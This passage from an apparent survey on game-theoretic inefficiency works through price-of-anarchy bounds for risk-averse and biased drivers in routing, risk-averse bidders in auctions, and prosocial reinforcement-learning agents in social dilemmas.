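The standard deviation is easier to interpret, since it resembles the extra time commuters allow to be sure of arriving on time. It is harder to work with because deviations do not add along a route. Suppose a driver with γ = 1 can start on a steady road that always takes 12 minutes or a variable one that takes 10 on average, with a deviation of 3. For that leg alone, the steady road is better, at 12 against 10 + 3 = 13. But if the trip continues on a road that takes 10 minutes on average with a deviation of 4,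 the variable start is better. The whole trip then has a deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so its average time plus deviation is 20 + 5 = 25, against 22 + 4 = 26 with the steady start.

The best route is therefore not always made up of the best parts, but fast route-finding methods rely on it being so. Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2018) report in *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing* that no algorithm was known for the mean-deviation model that is guaranteed to be fast in the worst case. Variances do add, so in the mean-variance model each road has the delay dₑ + γσₑ², and the drivers behave like selfish drivers who pay a toll on unpredictable roads.

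Both models can produce odd choices. With γ = 2 per hour, a mean-variance driver prefers a route that always takes 2 hours to one that takes either 10 minutes or 2 hours with equal probability. The second route is never slower, but the driver rates it as equal to a certain delay of about 2.8 hours. Lianeas and colleagues reply that such choices can make sense where certainty matters more than speed, as in live audio or video, where irregular delays spoil the signal.

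### Two roads, one of them unpredictable

Suppose the highway takes 1 hour on average with a variance of 0.25, and the shortcut takes exactly 1.5x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. All drivers have γ = 2 per hour.

If the drivers were risk-neutral (γ = 0), two thirds would take the shortcut and everyone's trip would average an hour. To risk-averse drivers, the highway feels like 1½ hours, so they all take the shortcut, which then takes 1½ hours. A planner minimising the average travel time would send only a third of the drivers down the shortcut, for an average of 50 minutes.

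| Traffic pattern | Share on the shortcut | Average trip | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | ⅓ | 50 minutes | 1 |
| Risk-neutral equilibrium | ⅔ | 60 minutes | 1.2 |
| Risk-averse equilibrium | 1 | 90 minutes | 1.8 |

The earlier objection to measuring social cost by average travel time was that these drivers choose to accept longer trips for certainty. It mostly doesn't apply here, because they are also worse off by their own standard. If risk-averse drivers copied the risk-neutral pattern, the two thirds on the shortcut would have a certain trip of 1 hour, and the third on the highway would have one that feels like 1½ hours. At their own equilibrium, the trip feels like 1½ hours to everybody, because extra drivers crowd the shortcut until it is no better than the highway.

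The result reverses if the shortcut is the unpredictable road. If the shortcut in Pigou's original example has a delay variance of 0.25, risk-averse drivers with γ = 2 perceive its delay as x + ½, so only half of them take it. This split is optimal, so the ratio to the optimum falls from 4/3 to 1.

Other kinds of caution help more reliably. Sekar and colleagues find that the worst-case ratio for linear delays falls when drivers overestimate congestion, and Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, study a similar pessimism about how many others will be on the road. Such drivers avoid roads that slow down with use, which selfish drivers tend to overuse, whereas a penalty on variance can fall on any road, overused or not.

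### The price of risk aversion

Nikolova and Stier-Moses define the price of risk aversion as the worst-case value of

(total average delay at the risk-averse equilibrium) / (total average delay at the risk-neutral equilibrium).

Comparing the risk-averse equilibrium with the risk-neutral one, rather than with the optimum, separates the effect of risk aversion from that of selfishness. In the two-road example, risk-averse drivers do 1.8 times as badly as the optimum, but risk-neutral drivers already do 1.2 times as badly, so risk aversion accounts for a factor of 1.5. Comparing with the optimum would also be uninformative when delays can be arbitrarily steep, because the price of anarchy is then unbounded even for risk-neutral drivers.

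The result depends on how unpredictable the roads are, measured by κ, the largest ratio of variance to average delay on any road at the risk-averse equilibrium. A road's perceived delay is at most 1 + γκ times its average delay. In the example, κ is 0.25 hours and γκ is ½. Without a limit on κ, the price of risk aversion has no limit either, because drivers would accept any amount of crowding to avoid a sufficiently unpredictable road.

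For mean-variance drivers who all have the same γ and make the same trip, Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove that the price of risk aversion is at most

1 + ηγκ,

where η is a whole number that depends on the shape of the network. It is 1 for series-parallel networks and 2 for Braess's network. The two-road example has γκ = ½ and a ratio of 1.5, so it reaches the bound. The formula does not mention the delay functions, which may be as steep as one likes.

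### Comparing two patterns of traffic

The proof compares the roads one by one. A road is relieved if it carries no more traffic at the risk-averse equilibrium than at the risk-neutral one, and crowded otherwise. A relieved road's average delay is no higher at the risk-averse equilibrium, and a crowded road's is no lower. Let the total traffic be 1, and let T and R be the average trip times at the risk-neutral and risk-averse equilibria.

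The simple case is a network with a route made up entirely of relieved roads. Risk-neutral drivers use all of these roads, so the route takes them T on average. With risk-averse traffic, its average delay is at most T, so its perceived cost is at most (1 + γκ)T. Any risk-averse driver could switch to this route, so none has a higher perceived cost. Their average delay is at most their perceived cost, so R ≤ (1 + γκ)T. A series-parallel network always has such a route.

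In Braess's network, the relieved roads may not form a complete route. Call the roads of the north route N1 and N2, those of the south route S1 and S2, and the one-way link from north to south L. If risk-averse drivers crowd onto N1, L and S2, the relieved roads are S1 and N2, which do not join up. An alternating path, which follows relieved roads forwards and crowded roads backwards, can still connect them. It goes along S1, back up L and along N2.

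Write N1, L and so on for the delays of these roads. Drivers who take N1, L and S2 could have reached the middle of the south route by S1, and could have finished the trip by N2. In perceived costs, therefore,

N1 + L ≤ S1 and L + S2 ≤ N2.

Adding these and subtracting L gives N1 + L + S2 ≤ S1 + N2 − L. The left side is the perceived cost of the trip, which is at least R. Converting the right side to average delays with the mark-up gives

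R ≤ (1 + γκ)·(S1 + N2) − L.

Risk-neutral drivers use S1 and then S2, so T = S1 + S2. Others use N2 when they could have taken L and S2, so N2 ≤ L + S2. Together these give

T ≥ S1 + N2 − L,

this time with the delays at the risk-neutral equilibrium. The bound on R gets no smaller if these delays replace its own, because S1 and N2 are relieved and L is crowded. So R is at most (S1 + N2 − L) + γκ·(S1 + N2). The first bracket is at most T. S1 and N2 each belong to a route that risk-neutral drivers use, so each takes at most T as well, and R ≤ (1 + 2γκ)T.

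In general, η is the number of separate forward stretches in the alternating path, so it is 2 for this path. The argument needs an alternating path in every network, and Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove that every network has one. For any group of junctions that includes the start but not the destination, the net traffic leaving the group is the same in both patterns. If every road leading out were crowded and every road leading in were relieved, the net traffic leaving would be higher in the risk-averse pattern, which is impossible. So there is always a relieved road leading out or a crowded road leading in, and the path can leave the group along it. The group can begin as the start alone and grow by one junction at a time, each reached along such a road, until it includes the destination.

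In a network with n junctions, an alternating path has at most about n/2 forward stretches, so the price of risk aversion is at most 1 + γκ·n/2 when n is even.

### Networks that reach the bound

Braess's network reaches 1 + 2γκ exactly. This example follows a construction in *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* (Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2015). Here γ is again 2 per hour and γκ is ½.

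| Road | Average delay in hours | Variance | Risk-neutral traffic | Risk-averse traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 and S2 | 0 up to half the traffic, then rising to ½ for all of it | 0 | ½ each | 1 each |
| N2 and S1 | 1 | ¼ | ½ each | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average trip** | | | **1 hour** | **2 hours** |

Risk-neutral drivers split equally between the north and south routes and face no congestion. Risk-averse drivers avoid the two unpredictable roads, so they all take N1, L and S2. Their trip takes 2 hours, and the alternatives seem just as long to them.

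Lianeas and colleagues get larger ratios by replacing N2 and S1 each with a copy of the whole network and adding steeper delays on the new N1 and S2. The resulting network has 8 junctions and a ratio of 1 + 4γκ. Each repetition of this step doubles both the number of junctions and the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. The bound is therefore exact whenever the number of junctions is a power of two. For other sizes, the known upper and lower bounds differ by less than a factor of 2.

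Delays in these networks must rise very steeply with traffic. In the 8-junction network, risk-neutral drivers split evenly over four routes and risk-averse drivers over three. The outermost roads take no time when they carry half the traffic, but an hour (for γκ = ½) when they carry two thirds.

If the delays are less steep, Lianeas and colleagues prove that the price of risk aversion on any network is at most (1 + γκ)P, where P is the ordinary price of anarchy for the same delay functions. Meir and Parkes had already proved this bound using smoothness. For some classes of delays, Lianeas and colleagues also construct examples whose ratio is 1 + γκP. The upper bound exceeds this ratio by P − 1, which matters little when γκ is large.

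| Network and delays | Upper bound | Value for γκ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Series-parallel, any delays | 1 + γκ | 1.5 |
| Braess, any delays | 1 + 2γκ | 2 |
| 16 junctions, any delays | 1 + 8γκ | 5 |
| 1,024 junctions, any delays | 1 + 512γκ | 257 |
| Any network, linear delays | 1.33 · (1 + γκ) | 2 |
| Any network, delays of degree 4 | 2.15 · (1 + γκ) | 3.2 |

For a city's road network, the bounds in the last two rows are much more useful. They also apply to the ratio to the optimum, which was 1.8 in the two-road example, because their proof does not assume that the comparison traffic is at equilibrium.

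All these results assume a single origin and destination. According to Lianeas and colleagues, Kleer and Schäfer later proved a similar bound for traffic with one origin and several destinations. With several origins and destinations, they found that the worst case grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

Less is known about the mean-deviation model. The lower bounds carry over, with κ as the largest ratio of standard deviation to average delay, because no route in the nested networks has more than one unpredictable road. The upper bound holds if the alternating path has one or two forward stretches, which covers series-parallel networks and Braess's network. Whether it holds for other networks was still an open problem in 2018. The difficulty is that the inequality N1 + L ≤ S1 compares two ways of reaching the same junction, and in the mean-deviation model this comparison depends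 on the rest of the trip.

### Uncertainty about one's place in a queue

Delays can also be uncertain because players don't know who will go first. Piliouras, Nikolova and Shamma (2016), in *Risk sensitivity of price of anarchy under uncertainty*, study atomic congestion games with uncertain costs and find that players' attitudes to uncertainty critically affect the outcome. In the version that *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* describes, the players on each road queue in a random order, and each waits only for those ahead.

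Suppose a player's delay equals their place in the queue. With x players on a road, the delays are 1, 2, …, x in some order, so they always add up to x(x + 1)/2. A risk-neutral player who joins x others expects to be in the middle, with a delay of 1 + x/2. A player who plans for the worst case assumes they will be last, with a delay of 1 + x.

| Attitude | Perceived delay when joining x others | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
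|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1 + x/2 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Assumes being last | 1 + x | 2 | 1 |

A player who assumes the worst makes the same choices as a full altruist, because joining x others raises the total delay by x + 1, the delay this player expects. Such players never want to leave an optimum, so the price of stability is 1. However, their worst equilibrium is worse than that of risk-neutral players, as is often true of altruists. The price of anarchy for both risk-neutral players and those who assume the worst is below the usual 5/2 for linear delays, partly because queuing players do not wait for those behind them.

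Under other attitudes to risk, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Lianeas and colleagues cite the work on queues as showing that it falls in some models of risk aversion and is unbounded in others. A mean-variance penalty is enough to make it unbounded. Suppose 198 players can each join a common queue or take a private road, and each has γ = 1 per minute. If 99 of them are in the queue, one more would expect to wait 50.5 minutes with a variance of 833.25, which that player would find as bad as a certain delay of 883.75 minutes. If each private road takes 883.75 minutes, the other 99 have no reason to join. The total delay is then about 92,400 minutes, compared with 19,701 if everyone queued, a ratio of 4.7. With ten times as many players, and private roads lengthened so that half of them again have no reason to join, the ratio is about 42, and it keeps growing as players are added.

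The bounds for routing exclude such examples by fixing κ. In a queue of n players, the variance of a player's place grows in proportion to n², but the average wait grows only in proportion to n, so no single κ covers queues of every length.

### Bidders who dislike risk

In an auction, a bidder risks paying without winning, or paying more than planned. *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (Kesselheim and Kodric, 2018) examines which auctions keep their price of anarchy guarantees when bidders are risk-averse. The price of anarchy here is a ratio of welfares, as in valid utility games.

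In their main model, a bidder who wins an item worth v and pays p values the result at a concave function of v − p, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. They fix the scale so that winning for free is still worth v and paying the full value is worth 0. Unlike in the work on routing, they measure welfare by the bidders' own risk-averse utilities plus the seller's revenue. Their guarantees also hold for the sum of the winners' plain values, so the choice of measure matters less here.

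Their positive result covers auctions whose smoothness proof considers, for each bidder, a change of strategy that can never leave that bidder with a loss. For these auctions, risk aversion at most doubles the bound on the price of anarchy. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder can always bid half of what the item is worth to them, and then either wins at a profit or pays nothing. Risk aversion makes this option no less attractive, since the concave function never lowers the value of a profit. The factor of 2 arises because the best possible welfare, measured by risk-averse utilities, can be up to twice the sum of the values. For first-price auctions, the bound rises from 1.58 to 3.16.

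Zhuang, Wang and Wang, in *Price of Anarchy for First Price Auction with Risk-Averse Bidders*, study first-price auctions of a single item. They find that if the seller is also risk-averse, the worst equilibrium has half the optimal welfare, a price of anarchy of 2. Second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, also guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal welfare if nobody bids more than the item is worth to them.

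In all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, the price of anarchy is at most 2 if bidders are risk-neutral. Kesselheim and Kodric show that it can be arbitrarily large with only three risk-averse bidders. Two of them usually value the item at less than 1 but very occasionally value it at up to some large number M, and then bid high. The third always values it at ⅓·ln(M/2), which is far more than the others' usual values. Whatever the third bidder offers, there is a small chance of losing and paying anyway. If sufficiently risk-averse, this bidder therefore stays out, and the item usually goes to someone who values it much less.

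The example requires extreme risk aversion. In the proof, the first two bidders can achieve welfare of at most 4, so the argument shows a welfare loss only if ⅓·ln(M/2) is above 4, which means that M is above about 325,000. At that point the third bidder weighs a loss nearly 7 trillion times as heavily as an equal gain. Kesselheim and Kodric note that the price of anarchy is bounded if there is a limit on how steeply losses count.

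They also try a model in which a bidder maximises expected profit minus γ times the standard deviation of profit, with γ between 0 and 1. This changes the ranking of the auctions.

| Auction | Risk-neutral bidders | Concave utility | Expected profit minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | at most 1.58 | at most 3.16 | at most 16 |
| Second-price, no overbidding | constant | constant | can be unlimited |
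| All-pay | at most 2 | unlimited | at most 16 |

In second-price auctions, the ratio is unbounded at γ = 1 in correlated equilibria, where the bidders' choices can depend on a shared random signal.

Kesselheim and Kodric give another example of the second model without payments. Two players share two items. The first names an item and gets it, and the second gets the other item or opts out. The first player hardly values either item and picks at random, so the second would get an item worth 7 with probability 1/6 and an item worth 1 otherwise. The expected value is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. With γ = 1, the second player perceives a utility of −0.24 and opts out, so almost all the possible welfare is lost. The second player turns down a free item that is always worth at least 1, much as the mean-variance driver turns down a route that is never slower.

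## Can one method cover any gap between what agents optimise and what counts as welfare?

For nonatomic traffic, one method covers most gaps between what drivers optimise and what counts as welfare, as long as all drivers share the same bias and the bias has a known limit. Meir and Parkes call the method biased smoothness, and it uses the same short proof to bound the price of anarchy for altruistic, pessimistic and risk-averse drivers. If drivers have different biases, the proof fails, and the available bounds are looser or depend on the shape of the network.

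### One condition for true and perceived delays

Let c(x) be a road's true delay when it carries traffic x, and let ĉ(x) be the delay that drivers perceive. The road is (λ, μ)-biased-smooth if, for all amounts of traffic x and y,

c(x)·x + ĉ(x)·(y − x) ≤ λ·c(y)·y + μ·c(x)·x,

where μ is below 1. The left side is the true total delay on the road plus the perceived delay of the extra traffic that y would bring. If drivers judge delays correctly, the left side is c(x)·y, and the condition is ordinary smoothness.

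Suppose that every road satisfies the condition with the same λ and μ. Let x now stand for the traffic on each road at an equilibrium of the game that drivers think they are playing, and let y stand for the optimal traffic. Every driver is on a route with the lowest perceived delay. If the perceived delays stayed as they are, moving drivers to their optimal routes could not lower the perceived total, so

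Σ ĉ(x)·x ≤ Σ ĉ(x)·y, summed over the roads.

The sum of ĉ(x)·(y − x) is therefore at least zero, and adding it to the true social cost C(x) gives

C(x) ≤ Σ [c(x)·x + ĉ(x)·(y − x)] ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x).

Rearranging gives a biased price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ). Meir and Parkes credit this theorem to Bonifaci and colleagues, who studied road tolls. The condition is the nonatomic counterpart of the one Chandan and colleagues use for finite games.

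The condition has to link the true and perceived delays, because checking the true game and the perceived game separately is not enough. Suppose Pigou's highway takes an hour and the shortcut takes x/20 hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, but drivers plan for 40 times the actual traffic. They perceive the shortcut's delay as 2x hours, so half of them use it, and the average trip takes about 31 minutes. If everyone took the shortcut, the trip would take 3 minutes. The ratio of the two averages is 10.25, although the price of anarchy is 1 in the true game and 8/7 in the perceived one. This ratio grows without limit if the drivers' overestimate increases and the shortcut speeds up in proportion.

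### Altruists, pessimists and risk-averse drivers

With linear delays ax + b, a driver with altruism level α perceives (1 + α)ax + b. The left side of the condition is then

a·[(1 + α)xy − αx²] + by.

With λ = 1, the term by also appears on the right, and the condition holds if

y² − (1 + α)xy + (α + μ)x² ≥ 0.

The left side of this inequality is a perfect square, and so never negative, if μ = (1 − α)²/4. The bound is therefore

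1/(1 − μ) = 4/((1 + α)(3 − α)),

which is the formula of Chen and Kempe, and it reaches 1 at α = 1. Above α = 1, a better choice is μ = 0 and λ = (1 + α)²/(4α), and the bound rises again. It is back at 4/3 when drivers count a minute of other people's delay as three minutes of their own.

At α = 1, the delays need not be linear. Fully altruistic drivers perceive c(x) + x·c′(x), which is the slope of the road's total delay x·c(x). The left side of the condition is then the height at y of the tangent to the total-delay curve at x. If the curve is convex, the tangent never rises above it, so the left side is at most c(y)·y. The condition therefore holds with λ = 1 and μ = 0, so the equilibrium is optimal on every network. Brown notes that researchers have long known the equivalent result for tolls, which requires all drivers to trade time for money at the same rate.

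Pessimists plan for q times the traffic they should expect. On a linear road they perceive aqx + b, exactly like altruists with α = q − 1, so their bound is

4/(4q − q²) for q between 1 and 2, and q²/(4q − 4) for larger q.

Drivers who plan for twice the expected traffic therefore reach the optimum without caring about anyone else. At q = 40 the bound is 10.26, which the example above almost reaches.

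This match with altruism does not hold when delays are steeper. On a road with delay x⁴, drivers who double the expected traffic (q = 2) perceive a delay of 16x⁴, while the marginal cost is only 5x⁴. If every road has a delay of the form ax⁴ + b, the worst ratio is 1.70 for q = 2, compared with 2.15 for drivers who judge traffic correctly. The ratio rises to 6.97 for q = 3.

Risk-averse drivers perceive a delay between c(x) and (1 + γκ)·c(x), where κ again limits the ratio of variance to average delay. There are two cases:

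- If y is at most x, the left side of the condition is at most c(x)·y. For linear delays, this is at most c(y)·y + ¼·c(x)·x, because xy ≤ y² + ¼x².
- If y is greater than x, the left side is at most (1 + γκ)·c(x)·y. This is at most (1 + γκ)·c(y)·y, because delays do not fall as traffic rises.

Both cases satisfy the condition with λ = 1 + γκ and μ = ¼, so the bound is (4/3)·(1 + γκ).

The first case leaves some slack, since it needs only λ = 1. Using the larger λ there allows μ to shrink to 1/(4(1 + γκ)), and the bound becomes

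(1 + γκ)²/(¾ + γκ).

Kleer and Schäfer (2016), in *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, prove that this bound is exact. For γκ = ½, the bound is 1.8 instead of 2, and the earlier example of an unpredictable highway reaches it.

### Pessimism on Braess's network

A bias can also correct most of the harm that selfishness causes. Meir and Parkes give an example on Braess's network, which has a north route (N1, then N2), a south route (S1, then S2) and a link from north to south. N1 and S2 take x² hours, N2 and S1 always take one hour, and the link takes no time.

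Drivers who judge traffic correctly all take N1, the link and S2, which takes 2 hours. At the optimum, about 15% of the traffic uses the link and the average trip takes 1.23 hours, so the ratio of the two times is 1.63.

Pessimists with q = 3 perceive a travel time of 9x² on N1 and S2. When they split evenly between the north and south routes, N1 and S2 each seem to take 2¼ hours. The route over the link seems to take 4½ hours and the other two 3¼, so nobody uses the link. The actual trip takes 1¼ hours, and the ratio falls to 1.02.

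| Drivers plan for | Traffic on N1 and on S2 | Average trip in hours | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actual traffic | 1 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 1.5 times as much | 0.67 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| 1.73 times as much | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 2 times as much, or more | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

At q = √3 (about 1.73), drivers perceive the marginal cost, 3x², so they reach the optimum. Once q reaches 2, the link is empty and more pessimism changes nothing, because the two remaining routes look equally bad. The loss here stays below 2%, whereas on Pigou's roads it has no limit. A designer who exaggerated congestion to reduce it would need to know which kind of network the drivers were on.

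### Drivers with different biases

The proof above uses a single perceived delay for each road. If one group overestimates a road's delay and another underestimates it, the second group may replace the first on that road without changing the road's total traffic. The condition limits only the effect of changes in total traffic, so it no longer gives a bound.

Meir and Parkes instead bound the cost of each group separately. They apply their externality theorem to perceived costs, so the bounds again depend on the serial-parallel width k, which is 1 for series-parallel networks.

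They still have to convert between perceived and true delays, and biased smoothness does this in both directions. Setting y = 0 in the condition gives ĉ(x) ≥ (1 − μ)·c(x). Setting y = 2x gives ĉ(x) ≤ 4λ·c(x) if the true delays are linear. If the perceived delays are linear too and everyone makes the same trip, the biased price of anarchy is at most

(16k/3) · (the average of λ/(1 − μ) over all drivers).

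For drivers who judge delays correctly, no conversion is needed, and their share of the traffic is simply multiplied by 4k/3.

A few badly biased drivers do limited harm on series-parallel networks. Suppose 90% of drivers judge delays correctly and 10% plan for ten times the actual traffic. The first group's total delay is at most 1.2 times the optimal social cost and the second group's is at most 1.48 times, so the total is at most about 2.7 times the optimum. If only 1% of drivers overestimate traffic this way, the total is at most about 1.5 times the optimum.

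Another bound holds on every network but depends on the largest bias. Let u be the greatest factor by which any driver overestimates a delay, and w the greatest factor by which any driver underestimates one. If true and perceived delays are polynomials of degree at most d, the ratio is at most

(d + 1)·(uw)^(d + 1).

The proof replaces true costs with perceived ones, which introduces a factor of w. It then applies Gairing and colleagues' bound of (d + 1)·(uw)ᵈ for games in which players have their own delay functions. Returning to true costs introduces another factor, u. With linear delays and some drivers who plan for ten times the traffic, the bound is 200, whether those drivers make up 1% or 99% of the traffic.

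The first bound has to depend on k. In the earlier example, drivers choose among five parallel roads, which they can also use in turn, and each road's delay in hours equals its traffic. Suppose we add a direct road that takes 2 hours. With one unit of traffic, each trip takes 12 minutes at the optimum.

Now suppose that 55% of the drivers misjudge the roads so badly that they travel along all five. If the other 45% judged delays correctly, they would spread over the five roads and need 38 minutes. If they instead plan for four times the actual traffic, each of the five roads seems to take more than 2 hours, so they use the direct road. Their trip then takes ten times as long as at the optimum, because their own bias multiplies the harm the other drivers do.

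Meir and Parkes leave open whether any bound can depend on the average bias alone, and whether their group-by-group method works for atomic games. Another problem with mixed populations is that the bounds apply only at equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists in these nonatomic games, but there may be several with different costs, and drivers who keep switching to routes they prefer may never reach one.

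### Measuring the effect of the bias alone

A bound relative to the optimum includes the loss from selfishness, so it cannot show that a small bias has a small effect. If drivers misjudge linear delays by at most a factor of 1.01 in either direction, the biased smoothness bound is (4/3)·1.01², or about 1.36, compared with 4/3 when there is no misjudgement.

Kleer and Schäfer compare the perceived equilibrium with the equilibrium of drivers who judge delays correctly. They call the worst-case ratio of the two social costs the deviation ratio. It generalises the price of risk aversion by allowing drivers to underestimate delays as well as overestimate them. Both ratios depend on the network and not on the delay functions. On some networks of parallel roads, the biased price of anarchy is unbounded while the deviation ratio is constant.

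If everyone makes the same trip and misjudges each road's delay by at most a fraction ε, the social cost rises by at most a fraction

nε/(1 − ε)

on a network with an even number n of junctions. With ε = 1%, this is 4% on Braess's network, but it allows the total delay to double on a network with 100 junctions. The bound is exact for every even n, whereas the nested networks of Lianeas and colleagues had reached the corresponding bound for risk aversion only when n was a power of two. Finding the most harmful misjudgements for one particular network is computationally intractable, even if its delays are linear.

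If drivers overestimate the delay of each route by at most a factor of 1 + ε, they reach an approximate equilibrium, in which every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one. This is because a driver's chosen route takes no longer than the driver believes, and the driver believes it is no slower than the route that is actually fastest. The perceived delay of that fastest route is at most 1 + ε times its true delay.

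Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games*, prove the converse, that every approximate equilibrium results from some misjudgement of the routes, for drivers who make the same trip and are equally sensitive to the misjudgement. Misjudging whole routes can do more damage than misjudging individual roads, because an error about a road affects every route that uses it. If ε = ⅓, errors about roads raise the total delay to at most 2.33 times its original value on a network with 8 junctions, while errors about routes can raise it without limit.

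The equivalence fails when drivers differ in sensitivity. Suppose half the drivers have γκ = ½ and half have γκ = 1½, and one road takes an hour on average but is unpredictable. The more cautious half may crowd onto a steady road until it takes 2½ hours, while the others stay on the unpredictable one. The average trip is then 1¾ hours, which is the worst case on any series-parallel network. In an approximate equilibrium with the same tolerances, the two halves could take roads of 1½ and 2½ hours while the one-hour road was empty, for an average of 2 hours. Perceived risk cannot produce this pattern, because all the drivers dislike the same uncertainty and differ only in how much.

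### How far a small tolerance can move the total

Kleer and Schäfer's bounds grow with the size of the network because delays can be arbitrarily steep. Cheng and Jiang instead fix the degree d of the delay functions and find exact limits on how much the total cost of an approximate equilibrium can differ from that of an exact one. For a small tolerance ε, the total cost can be higher or lower by a fraction of about √(dε), however many roads there are. With linear delays, a tolerance of 1% can change the total cost by about 10%.

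Their example joins ten copies of Pigou's two roads end to end. Selfish drivers take all ten shortcuts, which takes 10 hours. Suppose instead that each driver takes the highway once and the shortcut on the other nine legs, with a tenth of the drivers on each highway. Every shortcut then carries 90% of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours instead of 1, so each trip takes 9·0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, 9% less than before. A driver who switched to using only shortcuts would need 9 hours, a tenth of an hour less, so everyone is within about 1% of the fastest route.

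A navigation app could use this tolerance to shorten trips. It also permits outcomes worse than the exact equilibrium, although on series-parallel networks the total cost can rise by at most a fraction ε. The table gives the range of costs for linear delays and a tolerance of 1%, where 1 is the cost of the exact equilibrium.

| Basis of the limits | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
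| Price of anarchy bounds | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Exact limits, any congestion game | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Exact limits, series-parallel networks with at most three roads per trip | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The bounds in the last two rows approach 1 as the tolerance shrinks to zero, but the bound in the first row does not. Drivers who overestimate the travel times of routes by at most 1% reach an approximate equilibrium of this kind, so the same bounds apply to such errors. These bounds are more informative about the effect of a small bias than a smoothness bound is, but they don't measure how far selfish drivers were from the optimum without the bias.

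### A limited bias and a shared true cost

Biased smoothness needs a limit on how far drivers' perceived delays differ from the true ones. A driver who doesn't know that a road exists acts as if its delay were infinite, and no finite λ covers that case. The proof uses the perceived delay only at the equilibrium traffic, so an analyst could in principle measure it there. But to predict the outcome, the analyst needs a limit that holds at every traffic level the drivers might produce.

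The method also needs one true cost that applies to everyone, such as minutes of delay. If all drivers have the same bias and the analyst treats their perceived cost as their real cost, the biased game becomes an ordinary game with an ordinary price of anarchy. This doesn't work if drivers' real costs differ.

Meir and Parkes show this on Pigou's two roads. Suppose 5% of the drivers value their time 100 times as much as the others do. Everyone takes the shortcut, because it is never slower than the highway, so every trip takes an hour. If the other 95% took the highway, their trips would be no longer, and the 5% would need only 3 minutes. Total travel time, weighted by its value to each driver, is about 5 times as high in the equilibrium as in this alternative. If 0.5% of the drivers value time 10,000 times as much as the rest, the ratio is about 41, and it has no upper limit. Both roads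 have linear delays, for which the ratio would be at most 4/3 if every driver's hour counted equally.

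## What happens when concern for others is trained into learning agents?

In most experiments so far, groups of learning agents earned more in total when researchers added other agents' rewards to each agent's own. The exceptions include a simulated town where about a third of the cars were learning agents. The average trip got 7% longer when those cars tried to minimise everyone's travel time, and 1% shorter when they were selfish.

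Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Researchers add concern for others by changing the reward. Each agent usually treats the others as part of its surroundings, although they are learning too.

### Stag hunters and envious harvesters

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies games in which the best outcome is an equilibrium but is risky to aim for. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both hunt a stag, a player who gathers mushrooms always earns 1, and a player who hunts alone loses 2. A selfish player should hunt only if the other is at least 75% likely to hunt. A player who weighs both rewards equally (α = 1) should hunt if that chance is at least 37.5%, because gathering mushrooms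 might leave the other to hunt alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that more concern in either player widens the range of starting expectations from which both learn to hunt. In their simplest two-player experiment, a single choice between hunting and gathering, making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both so. One prosocial learner helped little in a grid version where the stag moves towards the nearest player. Both players gathering is still an equilibrium at α = 1, because a lone hunter would cut the pair's total from 2 to −1. If players don't randomise, the price of anarchy is therefore 2 with or without altruism, but altruism changes how often learners end up at the bad equilibrium.

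Training agents to care about others did not help in a game where five players choose how much effort to put into a project whose success depends on the lowest effort. Even when all five were prosocial, they coordinated poorly. A player who raises their effort alone is worse off and benefits nobody, so an altruist has no more reason to do so than a selfish player.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five agents a dislike of unequal rewards. Some agents lost reward when they earned more than others, which resembles guilt, and some lost reward when they earned less, which resembles envy. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. An agent can also give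 up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, but only when most of the group had it. Two of the five agents then learned to clean steadily. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent saved the apples by fining the agents who took too many. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained. An envious agent is spiteful towards anyone who is ahead, so this is another case in which some spite removes a bad outcome.

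### How much self-interest learners can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level, described earlier, for seven-agent versions of these two games. Each agent kept a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the other six.

Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents, adding them one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but larger groups stripped the patches bare because each agent bore too little of the damage it caused. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training the agents for 9,000 more episodes at each step, and ran the procedure five times. They took the self-interest level to be the largest s at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

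| Share kept | Equivalent α | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimates are 0.29 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 for Clean Up, or altruism levels of about 0.4 and 0.5. More sharing did not raise total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when their actions still clearly affect their own reward. After training in Clean Up, one agent in a recorded run cleaned the river full-time, picked no apples and earned only its share of the others' rewards.

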